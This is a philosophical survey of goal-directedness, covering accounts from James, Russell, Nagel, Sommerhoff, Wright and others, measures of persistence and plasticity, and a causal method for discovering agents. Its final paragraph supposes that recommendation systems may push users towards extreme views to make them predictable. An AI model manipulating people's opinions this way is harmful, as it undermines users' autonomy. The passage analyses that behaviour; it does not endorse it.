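# Goal-directedness without a fixed mechanism: how one general target can be reached by varying means

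## What it means to reach one outcome by different means

Goal-directedness is the tendency of some systems to keep bringing about a particular kind of outcome even when the starting point, the obstacles or the available means change. Philosophers and biologists have ascribed it to people, rats, growing embryos, kidneys, thermostats and heat-seeking missiles, but they disagree about what it consists in and which of these literally have it. The subject belongs to teleology, the study of ends and purposes.

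In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings fly to the magnet and stick, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it for as long as the magnet stays there, and none goes round the edge. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog at the bottom of a jar of water. If another jar is inverted over them, the bubbles lodge under its base, while the frog searches about, swims back down and comes up outside the rim. Romeo and the frog change their path to reach the same end, whereas the filings and bubbles keep to one path, and whether they arrive depends on what happens to be in the way.

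James took this pattern of reaching one outcome by different means as the mark of a mind. Many later writers accepted the pattern but did not infer a mind from it, because a thermostat also varies what it does to reach one result, and few people want to say that a thermostat has desires.

### Terms

Romeo has a general target, which is an outcome specified as a type or set of states, any of which counts as success, regardless of how it comes about. Meeting Juliet in the garden or on the balcony would count. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the target from a range of starting points and by different routes. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the target after a disturbance. Both often depend on compensation, a change in one part of a system that offsets a disturbance elsewhere, so that the system still reaches the target. For example, a furnace burns for longer when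 somebody opens a window in January.

Equifinality is a simpler notion. It means reaching the same end state from different initial conditions or by different paths. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought that it characterised organisms and not physical devices, but computer models of such behaviour have since blurred that distinction. The term describes only the pattern and leaves open whether any part of the system was compensating.

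A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce the phenomenon to be explained. A teleological explanation explains a process or action by the end it is directed towards. Romeo may have gone over the wall both because his leg muscles contracted and because he wanted to get to Juliet, and much of the philosophical dispute is about how these two explanations are related.

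### Russell's marks of goal-directed activity

The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, an abridged reprint of a chapter from 1945, listed the features that such activity normally shows, whether it is behaviour, physiology or growth:

1. Action stops when the organism reaches the goal.
2. If the organism does not reach the goal, action usually continues.
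3. The action may vary. The organism may try another method when one fails or, where several methods normally work together, step up the others to make good a deficiency in one.
4. The same goal may come about in different ways and from different beginnings, so that the end state is more constant than the way of reaching it.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

In one of his cases, an experimenter bleeds a rabbit, and its marrow makes new red cells until the count is back to normal. If the experimenter quickly transfuses the lost amount, the marrow does not begin. Reaching the end state stops the activity, whether the animal or the experimenter brings it about. In another case, *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached to a surface, bends away from a stream of irritating particles, then reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into its tube, and finally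 tears itself loose and swims off. Plasticity has limits, which can be quite narrow. A dung beetle without its hind legs pushes its ball with its middle legs and the stumps, but one that has lost only its forelegs is helpless.

Russell conceded that some of his marks are not unique to living things. A stone rolling downhill also stops at the bottom, and some physical systems reach the same equilibrium from many starting points, as a marble does in a bowl. He distinguished living things by their active persistence and their use of alternative means.

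The fifth mark is the weak one. Russell inferred from it that goal-directed activity cannot result from material conditions alone, but his cases do not support that. They show that outside conditions, such as the food supply, do not determine the outcome by themselves. The organism's internal state is also a material condition, and the examples do not rule out that the two together fully determine the outcome.

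### Three kinds of variation

Russell's phrase "different ways" is imprecise, and so is the usual definition of plasticity. In *Function and Teleology*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Garson describes plastic systems as reaching the same effect from several initial configurations and through different "mechanisms or pathways". A new pathway is different from a new mechanism, but writers often conflate the two with each other and with differences between systems.

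In route variation, one unchanged mechanism reaches the target by different paths. A thermostat keeps the furnace on for an hour on a cold day and for five minutes on a mild day, and the room's temperature follows a different curve each time. The sensor and switch work the same way on both days. In mechanism substitution, one system reaches the same target through a different internal process when the usual one is unavailable. In multiple realisation, systems with different underlying mechanisms have the same higher-level property or goal.

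A woman walks to the same office every morning, finding her way by recognising shops and street corners. When roadworks close one street, she takes the next one and picks up her landmarks further on. This is route variation, because her path changes while she still navigates by landmarks. On another morning, fog hides the shops, so she counts turnings along her usual streets instead. This is mechanism substitution, because a different internal process guides her along the same path. A blind colleague walks to the same office by feeling the kerb and counting his steps. The goal is multiply realised, because the two of them reach it through different processes. This would be true even if each had only one method and never varied the route.

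Evidence for one of these is therefore not evidence for the others. An observer who watched the woman make a hundred successful detours would not know whether she can manage in fog. Seeing her succeed in fog, the observer would learn nothing about the colleague. And an observer who discovered that the two steer differently would still not know what either would do if the usual method failed.

Route variation, substitution and multiple realisation also require different tests. An investigator can test for route variation by blocking a path or moving the starting point. Testing for substitution requires disabling the usual process and then establishing that another one took over, because the damaged mechanism may still produce the outcome with its remaining parts. Testing for multiple realisation requires looking inside at least two systems.

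Wounds close partly because the tissue underneath contracts and partly because skin cells spread across the surface. Russell quotes the surgeon Alexis Carrel as saying that if an experimenter prevents either process, the other speeds up and the wound heals at the same rate. Russell relied on a book for general readers, but if Carrel was right, a process that was already running compensates for the one that was blocked. The newt's eye is a better candidate for substitution. When a newt loses the lens, cells at the upper edge of the iris lose their pigment, multiply and form a new one, although the iris has no part in making the lens of an embryo. The substitution is only partial, since the later stages resemble normal development. Garson reports another example from the philosopher David Hull, in which sweating may rid the body of excess water if the kidneys fail to, and no single feedback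 system clearly governs both.

Some cases are hard to classify as either substitution or route variation. James described a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot and, after a physiologist amputates that foot, often uses the left. The second wipe uses another leg with its own muscles and nerves, which looks like substitution. But perhaps a single mechanism in the spinal cord moves whichever foot can reach the acid, and the frog shows only route variation. The answer depends partly on grain, meaning how finely the investigator distinguishes states, routes or outcomes, and partly on where the investigator draws the boundary of the mechanism. The woman in the fog raises the same issue, since someone could credit her with one general ability to use any available cue. The distinction is still meaningful, because once the investigator has specified which parts and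 activities make up the mechanism, it is a matter of fact whether the same ones operated on both occasions.

### How a future end could explain anything

The woman turned down the next street to get to the office. Her arrival comes after the turn, and causes come before their effects, so it is hard to see how the arrival could explain the turn. Garson raises the same puzzle about organs. A kidney must be in the body before it can filter blood, so how could the filtering explain why the kidney is there?

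The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) lists backward causation among four reasons that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave for the continuing controversy over teleology. The others are that teleological notions seem to posit a special life-force, seem incompatible with mechanistic explanation, and attribute the action of a mind where there is none. The worry about a life-force had some basis, since equifinality in living things led the embryologist Hans Driesch to embrace vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web.

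The charge of backward causation is nonetheless weak. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that a teleological explanation does not require the end ever to come about. A knife is for cutting even if it never leaves the drawer. The woman turned down the side street in order to get to work, even if a burst water main then forced her to go home. She never arrived that morning, so her arrival cannot have caused the turn. If the same explanation holds on mornings when she does arrive, it does not depend on a future cause then either.

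This answers an objection but does not explain goal-directedness. If the end may never occur, something about the system's present state or its past must direct it at that end rather than another. Tugby grants that unfulfilled ends leave hard questions of this kind.

Garson describes two familiar answers. One appeals to a goal representation, an inner state that stands for the target and helps cause the behaviour that leads to it. For example, a woman travels to her office because she already has an idea of being there, and such an idea can cause the behaviour that follows it. James held much the same view. This account works well for commuters but rather poorly for the iris of a newt.

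The alternative is a historical explanation. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, so the effect cited in the explanation is in the past. This kind of history can explain why newts have eyes that repair themselves, but it does not describe what directs the cells of a particular eye to form a lens.

### Goals and functions

The historical answer was developed to explain functions, which are not the same as goals. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) argues that any biological trait may have a function, but only activities, processes, and the organisms that engage in them are candidates for goals. For example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what they are trying to achieve.

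The function of a behaviour and its goal are often the same. If a bird dances to attract mates, it seems to make no difference whether a biologist calls attracting them the function of the dance or its goal. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the two can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. He said their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps, while the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. He concluded that a function may either accompany the goal or result from it.

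Okasha accepts Wright's first possibility, that a function can be a mere correlate of a goal. The plankton example still shows this once its biology is corrected. Light is the main cue to which the plankton respond, but moving probably benefits them by helping them avoid predators, and oxygen is unlikely to be the reason. Wright's other possibility, that a function can lie downstream of the goal, is less secure. If a behaviour brings about the goal and the goal in turn brings about some benefit to survival, then reaching the goal also promotes survival and could equally well be called the function. Which of these effects we call the function is partly a matter of convention.

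An experimenter can look for the plankton's goal by moving a lamp and watching what the plankton do to keep the light constant. But in a tank without predators, this experiment would not indicate what the behaviour is for.

### The main views

Philosophers and scientists have proposed several accounts of what makes a system directed at one end and not another. On the systems view, a goal is whatever state a system's internal adjustments tend to secure despite disturbances. On a related proposal, behaviour is goal-directed when it occurs because it tends to bring about the end. Others look for a particular kind of cause inside the system, such as a feedback loop that corrects departures from the target, an evolved program or a goal representation. Field theorists think direction comes from a larger structure that surrounds the system and guides it without dictating each step. Organisational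 theorists think it comes from the way a living system maintains the conditions of its own existence. Defenders of the intentional stance hold that a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Some metaphysicians consider laws of nature that would fix an end state directly and leave open the steps that lead to it.

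## Goals as patterns of compensation

A falcon adjusts its flight when the pigeon ahead of it swerves, and a heat-seeking missile does the same when an aircraft turns. On the systems view, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel called the system-property view, both are goal-directed because each reaches one kind of outcome, or stays on course for it, under many different conditions. On this view, it does not matter what they are made of or that the falcon grew from an egg while the missile was built in a factory.

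This view has the advantage of covering kidneys and missiles as well as people, without crediting a kidney with desires. It is also easy to test, because we can find out whether the missile is pursuing the aircraft by moving the aircraft and seeing whether the missile follows. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why the view's defenders leave designers out of their account. If a missile had its goal only because an engineer intended it to, we would be explaining one goal by another, which would itself need explaining. Designers also make mistakes. The cyberneticians Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener pointed out that a weapon could home in on innocent people, whatever its designer had in mind. In that case, the weapon's behaviour would be a better guide to its goal than the designer's intention.

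Nagel also argued, less convincingly, that goal-directedness should be defined in terms of behaviour. Nobody sees the program behind a process, he said, so we judge whether it is goal-directed by watching it. Okasha objects that this confuses how we can tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. Doctors, for example, recognised measles by its rash long before they knew of the virus that makes an illness measles.

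### Braithwaite's variancy

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave the view an exact form in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). A system's initial state and the set of conditions around it, which he called field conditions, together determine a chain of events that either ends in the goal or does not. For a given initial state, the variancy is the collection of all the sets of field conditions under which the chain ends in the goal. The behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member.

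Suppose a hungry rat is in a maze with four doors, any of which leads to food, and an experimenter can open or shut each door, making sixteen possible arrangements. A rat that tries every door gets the food in fifteen of them, so its variancy has fifteen members. A rat that uses only the north door gets the food in the eight arrangements where that door is open.

If we know the variancy, we can predict the outcome without knowing the route. If the experimenter always leaves at least one door open, then every arrangement that could come up tonight is in the first rat's variancy, and we can predict that it will eat without knowing which door it will use. Braithwaite thought teleological explanation was most worthwhile when we know the variancy from past successes rather than by working it out from causal laws.

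Requiring more than one member is a very weak condition, though. The second rat meets it, although it does exactly the same thing in all eight arrangements. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised a more general worry, which Kodaj (2023) discusses in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*. Suppose a rat finds the food from just one starting position. If we describe positions so finely that moving a single molecule produces a new one, the rat now succeeds from hundreds of positions. Kodaj replies that we should describe the activity and its end at the same level of detail. This prevents the inflated count, but instead of counting, it would be better to ask how large a share of a specified range of conditions the system can cope with, and whether it copes by doing different things in different conditions.

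### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff had already made the second of these points central in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He called the pattern directive correlation and gave it four terms. The coenetic variable (from the Greek for "common") is an earlier condition that influences both the response, which is what the system does, and the state of the environment at the same moment. The focal condition is the outcome that follows. The response is directively correlated with the environment if, as the coenetic variable changes within some range, the response and environment change together in a way that still brings about the focal condition. Mismatched pairs, with the response for one value of the coenetic variable and the environment for another, must also be ones that would not have brought it about.

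Suppose a room loses 0.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. A controller reads a thermometer on the outside wall and sets the furnace accordingly. The room is at 20°C at six in the morning, and the focal condition is that it is still at 20°C at seven. The coenetic variable is the outside temperature at six, and we assume the air outside stays at that temperature until seven.

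| Outside temperature at six (coenetic variable) | Heat loss just after six (environment) | Furnace output just after six (response) | Room at seven (focal condition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 2 kW | 2 kW | 20°C |
| 0°C | 4 kW | 4 kW | 20°C |
| −10°C | 6 kW | 6 kW | 20°C |

An output of 4 kilowatts keeps the room at 20°C when it is 0°C outside, but it would push the room towards 30°C if it were 10°C outside, and let it cool towards 10°C if it were −10°C. A furnace jammed at 4 kilowatts would also keep the room at 20°C when it is 0°C outside, but there would be no directive correlation, because its output would have been the same in any weather. Sommerhoff's scheme thus distinguishes a system that adjusts to conditions from one that happens to suit the current ones.

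Directive correlation comes in degrees, depending on the range over which it holds. If the furnace can produce at most 8 kilowatts, the correlation holds until the outdoor temperature reaches −20°C and fails below that. It is also relative to a particular variable, and this heating system compensates for the weather but not for open windows. If somebody opens a window on a freezing morning and doubles the heat loss, the outdoor thermometer does not register the change, so the furnace stays at 4 kilowatts and the room cools towards 10°C. A thermostat inside the room would compensate for both the weather and the window, because it works by negative feedback from the room's temperature. The outdoor controller has no such feedback and still satisfies Sommerhoff's definition, so his account is broader than those that identify goal-directedness with feedback.

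### Nagel's compensating parts

Nagel's main concern was compensation between the parts of a system. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) he described a system S with a goal state G and parts that can each be in various states. Suppose S is in G, and one part changes in a way that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed the same. Nagel called such a change a primary variation. S is directively organised if the other parts then change so that it stays in G or returns to it. One of his examples was human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent water because the body adjusts when the proportion rises or falls. The wider the range of primary variations a system can offset, the more directively organised it is. We can also count changes in the environment as primary variations. The definition doesn't specify what the parts are or how they influence each other.

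Nagel also required the parts to be independent, a condition he took from Sommerhoff and later called orthogonality. The state of one part at a given moment must not by itself determine the state of another at that moment. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a set of spinning arms that reduces the steam supply when an engine runs too fast. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can spin at any speed, whatever the speed of the engine. The two speeds match only because the governor and engine are connected. Similarly, the furnace could have failed to respond to the cold.

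### The marble in the bowl

Nagel needed the orthogonality condition because of cases like a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls to the bottom from wherever someone releases it, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. Few people would say that the marble has a goal. Orthogonality excludes it because its displacement and the force that returns it to the bottom are not independent. Given gravity and the shape of the bowl, the marble's position determines the force.

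Okasha calls orthogonality somewhat obscure. It also seems to count too many things as goal-directed. For example, a door may have a spring that pulls it shut. If someone unhooks the spring, any angle of the door is compatible with any length of the spring, just as with the engine and the governor. The door therefore passes Nagel's test, but it is hard to see why it should be any more goal-directed than the marble.

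Kodaj's definition of a goal does not require orthogonality. He holds that a thing has the goal of reaching a state if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach that state. This is half of his definition of the "spooky" teleology that modern science supposedly abolished. The other half is that the disposition does not reduce to the properties of the thing's parts or of other things. Someone who rejects the second half can still accept the first.

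Garson objects, according to Kodaj, that the marble is both plastic and persistent, so a definition of this kind wrongly gives it a goal. Kodaj replies that the marble is not persistent. If we put barriers on the inside of the bowl, so that it resembles a maze, the marble gets stuck on the way down, whereas a rat in a maze finds another route. He also considers the Sun's attraction of the Earth. Nothing can block it, so one might say that this disposition persists despite every obstacle. He answers that where obstruction is impossible, this is true only in an empty sense, and genuine persistence requires more. Electric forces can be obstructed, and they do not find a way around the obstruction.

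The barrier test picks out a real difference between the rat and the marble, much as James's card did with Romeo and the iron filings. But it would also exclude many of the machines that the systems view was meant to include. A thermostat corrects for cold weather, as the marble corrects for nudges, but if someone cuts the wire to its furnace, it has no other way to heat the room. Rats also get stuck if the walls are high enough, and a marble would get past low barriers if someone kept shaking the bowl. Each of these systems copes with some disturbances and not others, so the barriers show only that the marble's persistence is limited to a narrow range of disturbances.

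A defender of the systems view would probably do better to stop looking for a sharp line between goal-directed systems and others. Braithwaite and Nagel already allowed that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and the marble could have very little of either. The drawback is that the category then becomes enormous and its members have little in common. Okasha points out that even among the standard biological cases, we can know how a salmon finds its native stream and learn nothing from it about how a salamander regrows a leg. He suspects that the resemblance may be superficial. The systems view is still defensible if the pattern of compensation is useful for prediction, as Braithwaite thought, but we can't infer from a shared pattern that two things work in the same way.

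### Goals that the system never reaches

The systems described so far usually reach their goals, but some systems never do. Tugby calls this the problem of failure and mentions machines that consistently overshoot their target and never recover. Okasha's example is a salmon whose native stream has dried up. If a goal is the outcome that a system actually reaches under many conditions, then neither the machines nor the salmon have a goal.

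The natural repair is to consider what the system would do. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. We can still say that if one had come out, the cat would have caught it, chasing it if necessary. (The cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, which raises the separate question of which goal it has.)

Tugby argues that this repair faces the same problems as defining dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in certain circumstances. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it some salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would have turned to the salmon and not caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. We could stipulate, as the philosopher David Lewis did for dispositions, that the relevant inner properties stay the same, so that the cat does not lose interest. But interference can also come from outside. Unusual shadows might disorient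 a bird of prey, so that it misses its target even though nothing relevant in the bird has changed. We could add "unless there is an obstacle", but nobody could list every possible obstacle. And if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the system would reach its goal unless something stopped it.

Tugby therefore recommends exploring whether goal-directedness is a real and irreducible property, though he does not claim to have shown that every reductive analysis must fail. The reductive project may be stronger than his examples suggest. The salmon and the shadows show that a system would fail in particular circumstances, but the systems view never required success in all of them. Tugby notes a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that a disposition requires only that the thing would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant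 cases. By that standard, the cat still has the goal of catching a mouse, because it would catch one in most situations where a mouse came out, and the situation with the salmon is an exception. The proposal would not help with the machine that always overshoots. A defender of the systems view would have to say either that the machine's goal is where it ends up, or that it would hit the target after some small repair, in which case the defender would have to explain what counts as small.

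### Basins and bits

A proportion of cases is defined only relative to a space of possibilities. Two writers on artificial intelligence have proposed definitions that make this space explicit.

In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. A building site with its builders is an example. Relatively few of the many possible arrangements of bricks and timber form a house, and if a wall blows down overnight, the builders put it up again. A satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because it does not return to its old orbit if something knocks it off course. Flint applies the definition to the whole system, builders and bricks together, so he does not have to identify an agent first or find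 a goal inside it.

The marble in the bowl meets this definition. The target set is the bottom, the basin is the inside of the bowl, and the marble returns to the bottom after any nudge that does not send it over the rim. But Flint also compares optimising systems in other respects, including whether a very small change would give the system a different target. Turning a dial changes a thermostat's target, whereas the marble would need a differently shaped bowl.

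Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) scores a single result by the fraction of possible outcomes that satisfy the goal at least as well. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction. If 4 of 1,024 equally weighted outcomes are at least as good as the actual one (counting the actual one itself), the fraction is 1/256 and the score is 8 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction.

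Woodfield's trick does not change the score if we divide every outcome evenly, because the measure uses a fraction. If we split each outcome into ten, 40 out of 10,240 is still 8 bits. Dividing only the bad outcomes and giving each piece full weight would raise the score, so someone has to justify the weights as well as supply the ranking. The measure also does not distinguish skill from luck. A random draw from the 1,024 outcomes would score at least 8 bits about once in 256 attempts. The jammed furnace on a freezing morning would score as well as the working one, because the score depends only on what happened that morning.

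### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Repeated trials get around this problem. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set aside the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and proposed two measures for systems that people already generally agree are goal-directed. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

N is the total number of moves, and G is the number of good moves, meaning those that bring the entity closer to the goal. R is the probability that a random move from the same place would do so. The numerator is the amount by which the entity's success rate exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could. P is therefore 1 if every move is good and 0 if the entity does only as well as chance. With 80 good moves out of 100 and R = 0.5, P = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

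R depends on the surroundings. If an entity on a square grid is in the same row as its goal and away from the edges, only one of its four possible moves brings it closer, so R is 0.25. The same 80 good moves then give a P of 0.73. If every move brings the entity closer, R is 1 and P is undefined.

Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the straight line that best fits path length plotted against starting distance from the goal over many runs. For an entity that always heads straight for the goal, each extra centimetre of starting distance adds one centimetre to the path, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra centimetre adds two centimetres to the path, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

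Braithwaite and Nagel called a system plastic if it reached the goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea observe that in one or two dimensions, without boundaries or repelling forces, even a random walker gets there eventually, so they ask instead how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance grows. Q therefore measures efficiency, not whether the system has more than one way of reaching the target. Because it uses only the slope of path length against starting distance, an animal that dithered for a hundred steps before every run and then went straight to the food would have a perfect score.

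Lee and McShea first applied the measures to *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles into a random new direction. Its runs get longer when the concentration of an attractive substance is increasing. A camera recorded the positions of bacteria in a narrow channel with a high concentration of attractant at one end and none at the other. Lee and McShea discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, classified each half-second of movement as towards or away from the high end, and calculated P separately for eleven bands along the channel, with R = 0.5. P was about 0.04 over most of the gradient, so about 52 of every 100 moves were towards the high end. It was around zero next to the high end and clearly higher in the last narrow band at the low end, but they attribute both results to how they filtered the tracks.

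For plasticity, they drew an arbitrary finishing line at position 300 on a scale from 0 at the high end to 1,022 at the low end. The slope was 1.401, so Q was 0.714. With the line at 100, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502.

In the other study, Lee and McShea drew a 17-by-9 grid on a metal plate, with about 2.5 cm between points, and hid a heat source underneath. The single human subject started at the centre and moved one finger along the grid lines until he found the source. He did this 40 times, with the source in different places. On average, he began to feel the heat at 3.92 units from the source, and his persistence was significantly higher within that distance. P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 units. Further away the values were erratic, and they were negative in two bands with only 8 and 10 moves. Some of the persistence outside the range of the heat probably arose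 because he avoided the edges of the plate to cover new ground. The slope for plasticity was 5.673, so Q was 0.176. This somewhat understates his efficiency, because the starting distance was measured in a straight line while his path followed the grid. A source four points across and four up is 5.7 units away but takes at least eight steps to reach.

Lee and McShea do not compare the two species, since the setups were so different. They conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent components of it, because the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity and the human had the reverse.

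The evidence for independence is weaker than it looks. In Lee and McShea's simplest case, an entity moves along a line one unit at a time with the same bias everywhere. If R is 0.5, each step brings it P units closer on average, so from a distance d it needs d/P steps on average. The slope is then 1/P, and Q equals P. A P of 0.04 should therefore give a Q of about 0.04, but the bacteria's Q values were more than ten times higher. Real bacteria do not move in equal steps, and the study used median path lengths, so the numbers need not match exactly. But the plasticity figures include only bacteria that reached the line during the recording. Those that wandered for a long time would tend to be left out, especially if they started far away, and this would make the slope too shallow. Lee and McShea acknowledge that long tracks may be under-represented but see no reason to expect a systematic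 bias in the slope, which seems optimistic.

The two measures can still differ in principle, because P counts moves and ignores their size. Lee and McShea imagine someone who works constantly at a goal in tiny zigzags. Nearly every move helps a little but the path is very long, so this person has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly makes small random movements but occasionally dashes straight towards the goal has low persistence and high plasticity.

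Neither measure would exclude the marble. In a bowl of thick syrup, it would creep straight to the bottom without overshooting, so every move would be good and the path as short as possible. P and Q would both be 1, well above the scores of the bacteria and the human. Lee and McShea say that their measures cannot be used to determine whether a system is goal-directed. The investigator has to decide that beforehand and must also know where the goal is.

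## Behaviour that depends on what it would bring about

A marble rolls down the side of a bowl because it is heavy and the bowl slopes, not because rolling leads to the bottom. Perhaps a rat turns left at a junction because turning left leads to food, and would turn right if the food were on the right. The philosophers Charles Taylor and Larry Wright thought that behaviour is goal-directed when it happens because of what it leads to.

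### Taylor's laws and Wright's conditions

Taylor argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that purposive behaviour follows laws under which a behaviour B occurs whenever the system and its surroundings are such that B is required for a goal G. Suppose the experimenter leaves open only one of the four doors in the maze with Braithwaite's rat each day. The rat uses the north door on Monday and the east door on Tuesday, because each is the only way to get food that day. A single law covers all four doors, and it would cover a fifth if the experimenter added one. The law has content because the experimenter can work out which door is required before she lets the rat in.

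"Required" is too strong a word, though. If two doors are open, neither is required, and the rat still goes through one of them to get food. Wright's version, which he published in 1973 and developed in a book in 1976, avoids this problem. In his view, B occurs for the sake of G if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The marble meets the first condition but not the second. The word "tends" also lets the conditions cover the salmon whose native stream has dried up, because swimming upstream generally brings salmon home.

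A man who dowses for water with a hazel twig is a harder case. He is certainly looking for water, but dowsing does not tend to find it, so he fails the first condition. We could explain his dowsing by his belief that it works, but that explanation would no longer rely on a tendency to find water.

### A causal connection as a cause

In *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (1998), Koons reads Taylor and Wright as describing a causal connection that is itself a cause. A rat's lever press causes food to arrive, which is ordinary causation. If the rat presses the lever because pressing causes food to arrive, the connection between pressing and food is one of the causes of the pressing.

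The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that Wright never explained how the truth of a statement about the present case could cause anything at present. She wanted to replace his second condition with one about the past, so that B occurs because earlier instances of B tended to bring about G. Koons replies that "B tends to bring about G" is a timeless fact about how the world works, not a fact about the present case, and he argues that such facts can be part of causal explanations.

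Koons may be right about that, but he still needs to explain how the fact affects the rat. In a box where levers always deliver food, if a rat that has never touched a lever presses one, it does not do so because levers deliver food. That fact can affect the rat only through something like its own experience or the fate of its ancestors. If the experimenter disconnects the lever overnight and the rat presses it the next morning, it is presumably pressing for food, although pressing no longer brings any. Millikan's wording fits this case better than Wright's, but it does badly when somebody tries something new. A woman who takes an unfamiliar street to her office is trying to get to work, although nobody has ever got there that way before. Koons makes a similar complaint about Millikan's treatment of functions, which implies that a newly invented widget has no function until its success has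 led to copies.

Koons also thinks that Wright's conditions are too broad. Ice in a rock crevice may hold the crevice open, and may still be there because it does so. A fast current may keep a channel free of silt, and may stay fast because the channel is clear. Neither seems to be for anything. Koons therefore adds that a state has a proper function only if the functions of the whole it belongs to mostly support one another, and this harmony helps explain why things of that kind exist. Organisms have such a set of functions, unlike blocks of ice.

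A simpler remedy for goals is to require both that the behaviour would stop if it no longer led to G and that whatever behaviour now leads to G would tend to replace it. The ice in the crevice fails the second condition. If the rock shifted so that ice could no longer hold the crevice open, the crevice would close and squeeze the ice out, and nothing else would hold it open. But if a rat's lever stops delivering food and a chain starts to, the rat will eventually leave the lever and pull the chain. This change of action need not be mechanism substitution, because the same process in the rat's brain may select both actions.

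### The mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues turned this requirement into a formal definition so that they could find out which parts of a system are agents without assuming the answer. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

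In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there, so its chance is

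*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and its chance if it chooses left is 0.30. Changing *p* or *q* can reverse the better choice.

| *p* (goes the way it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
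| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

An ordinary causal graph of this situation has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of these three, which fixes how it depends on what influences it. The mechanism variable for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for its position is *p*, and the one for the cheese is *q*. An experimenter who changes a mechanism variable, for example by changing the ice for a long series of trials, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and she looks at its decision rule after the learning has settled. If she only pushes the mouse to the left once, it has no chance to adapt.

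She can then find the agent and its goal in four steps:

1. She keeps *q* at 0.9 and lowers *p* from 0.75 to 0.25. The mouse switches from right to left, so she draws an arrow from the slipperiness of the ice to the decision rule.
2. She keeps *p* at 0.75 and lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.1. The mouse switches again, so she draws an arrow from the location of the cheese to the decision rule.
3. She hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and varies *p* once more. The mouse no longer adapts to the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means.
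4. She puts the mouse in a square of her own choosing, whatever it decides, and varies *q*. The mouse no longer adapts to the location of the cheese, which shows that it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

She concludes that the mouse's choice is a decision and that the cheese is its goal. The new arrows point towards the decision rule, opposite to the ordinary ones. Still, no cause comes after its effect, because the mouse learned about the ice and the cheese on earlier trials.

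This procedure also distinguishes the mouse from the ice in the crevice, because only the mouse's rule changes. If ice stopped holding the crevice open, the ice would soon be gone, but it would still be true that ice stays wherever it has room.

Kenton and colleagues use the same idea to distinguish an influence that a system is trying to have from a side effect. Some content-recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views because this makes them easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that changing people's opinions would not increase its reward. But if engineers fit the model to past users' clicks, it will partly reflect how recommendations changed those users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would differ and so would the system's policy. The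 system would therefore count as trying to influence opinions, even though it was designed not to.

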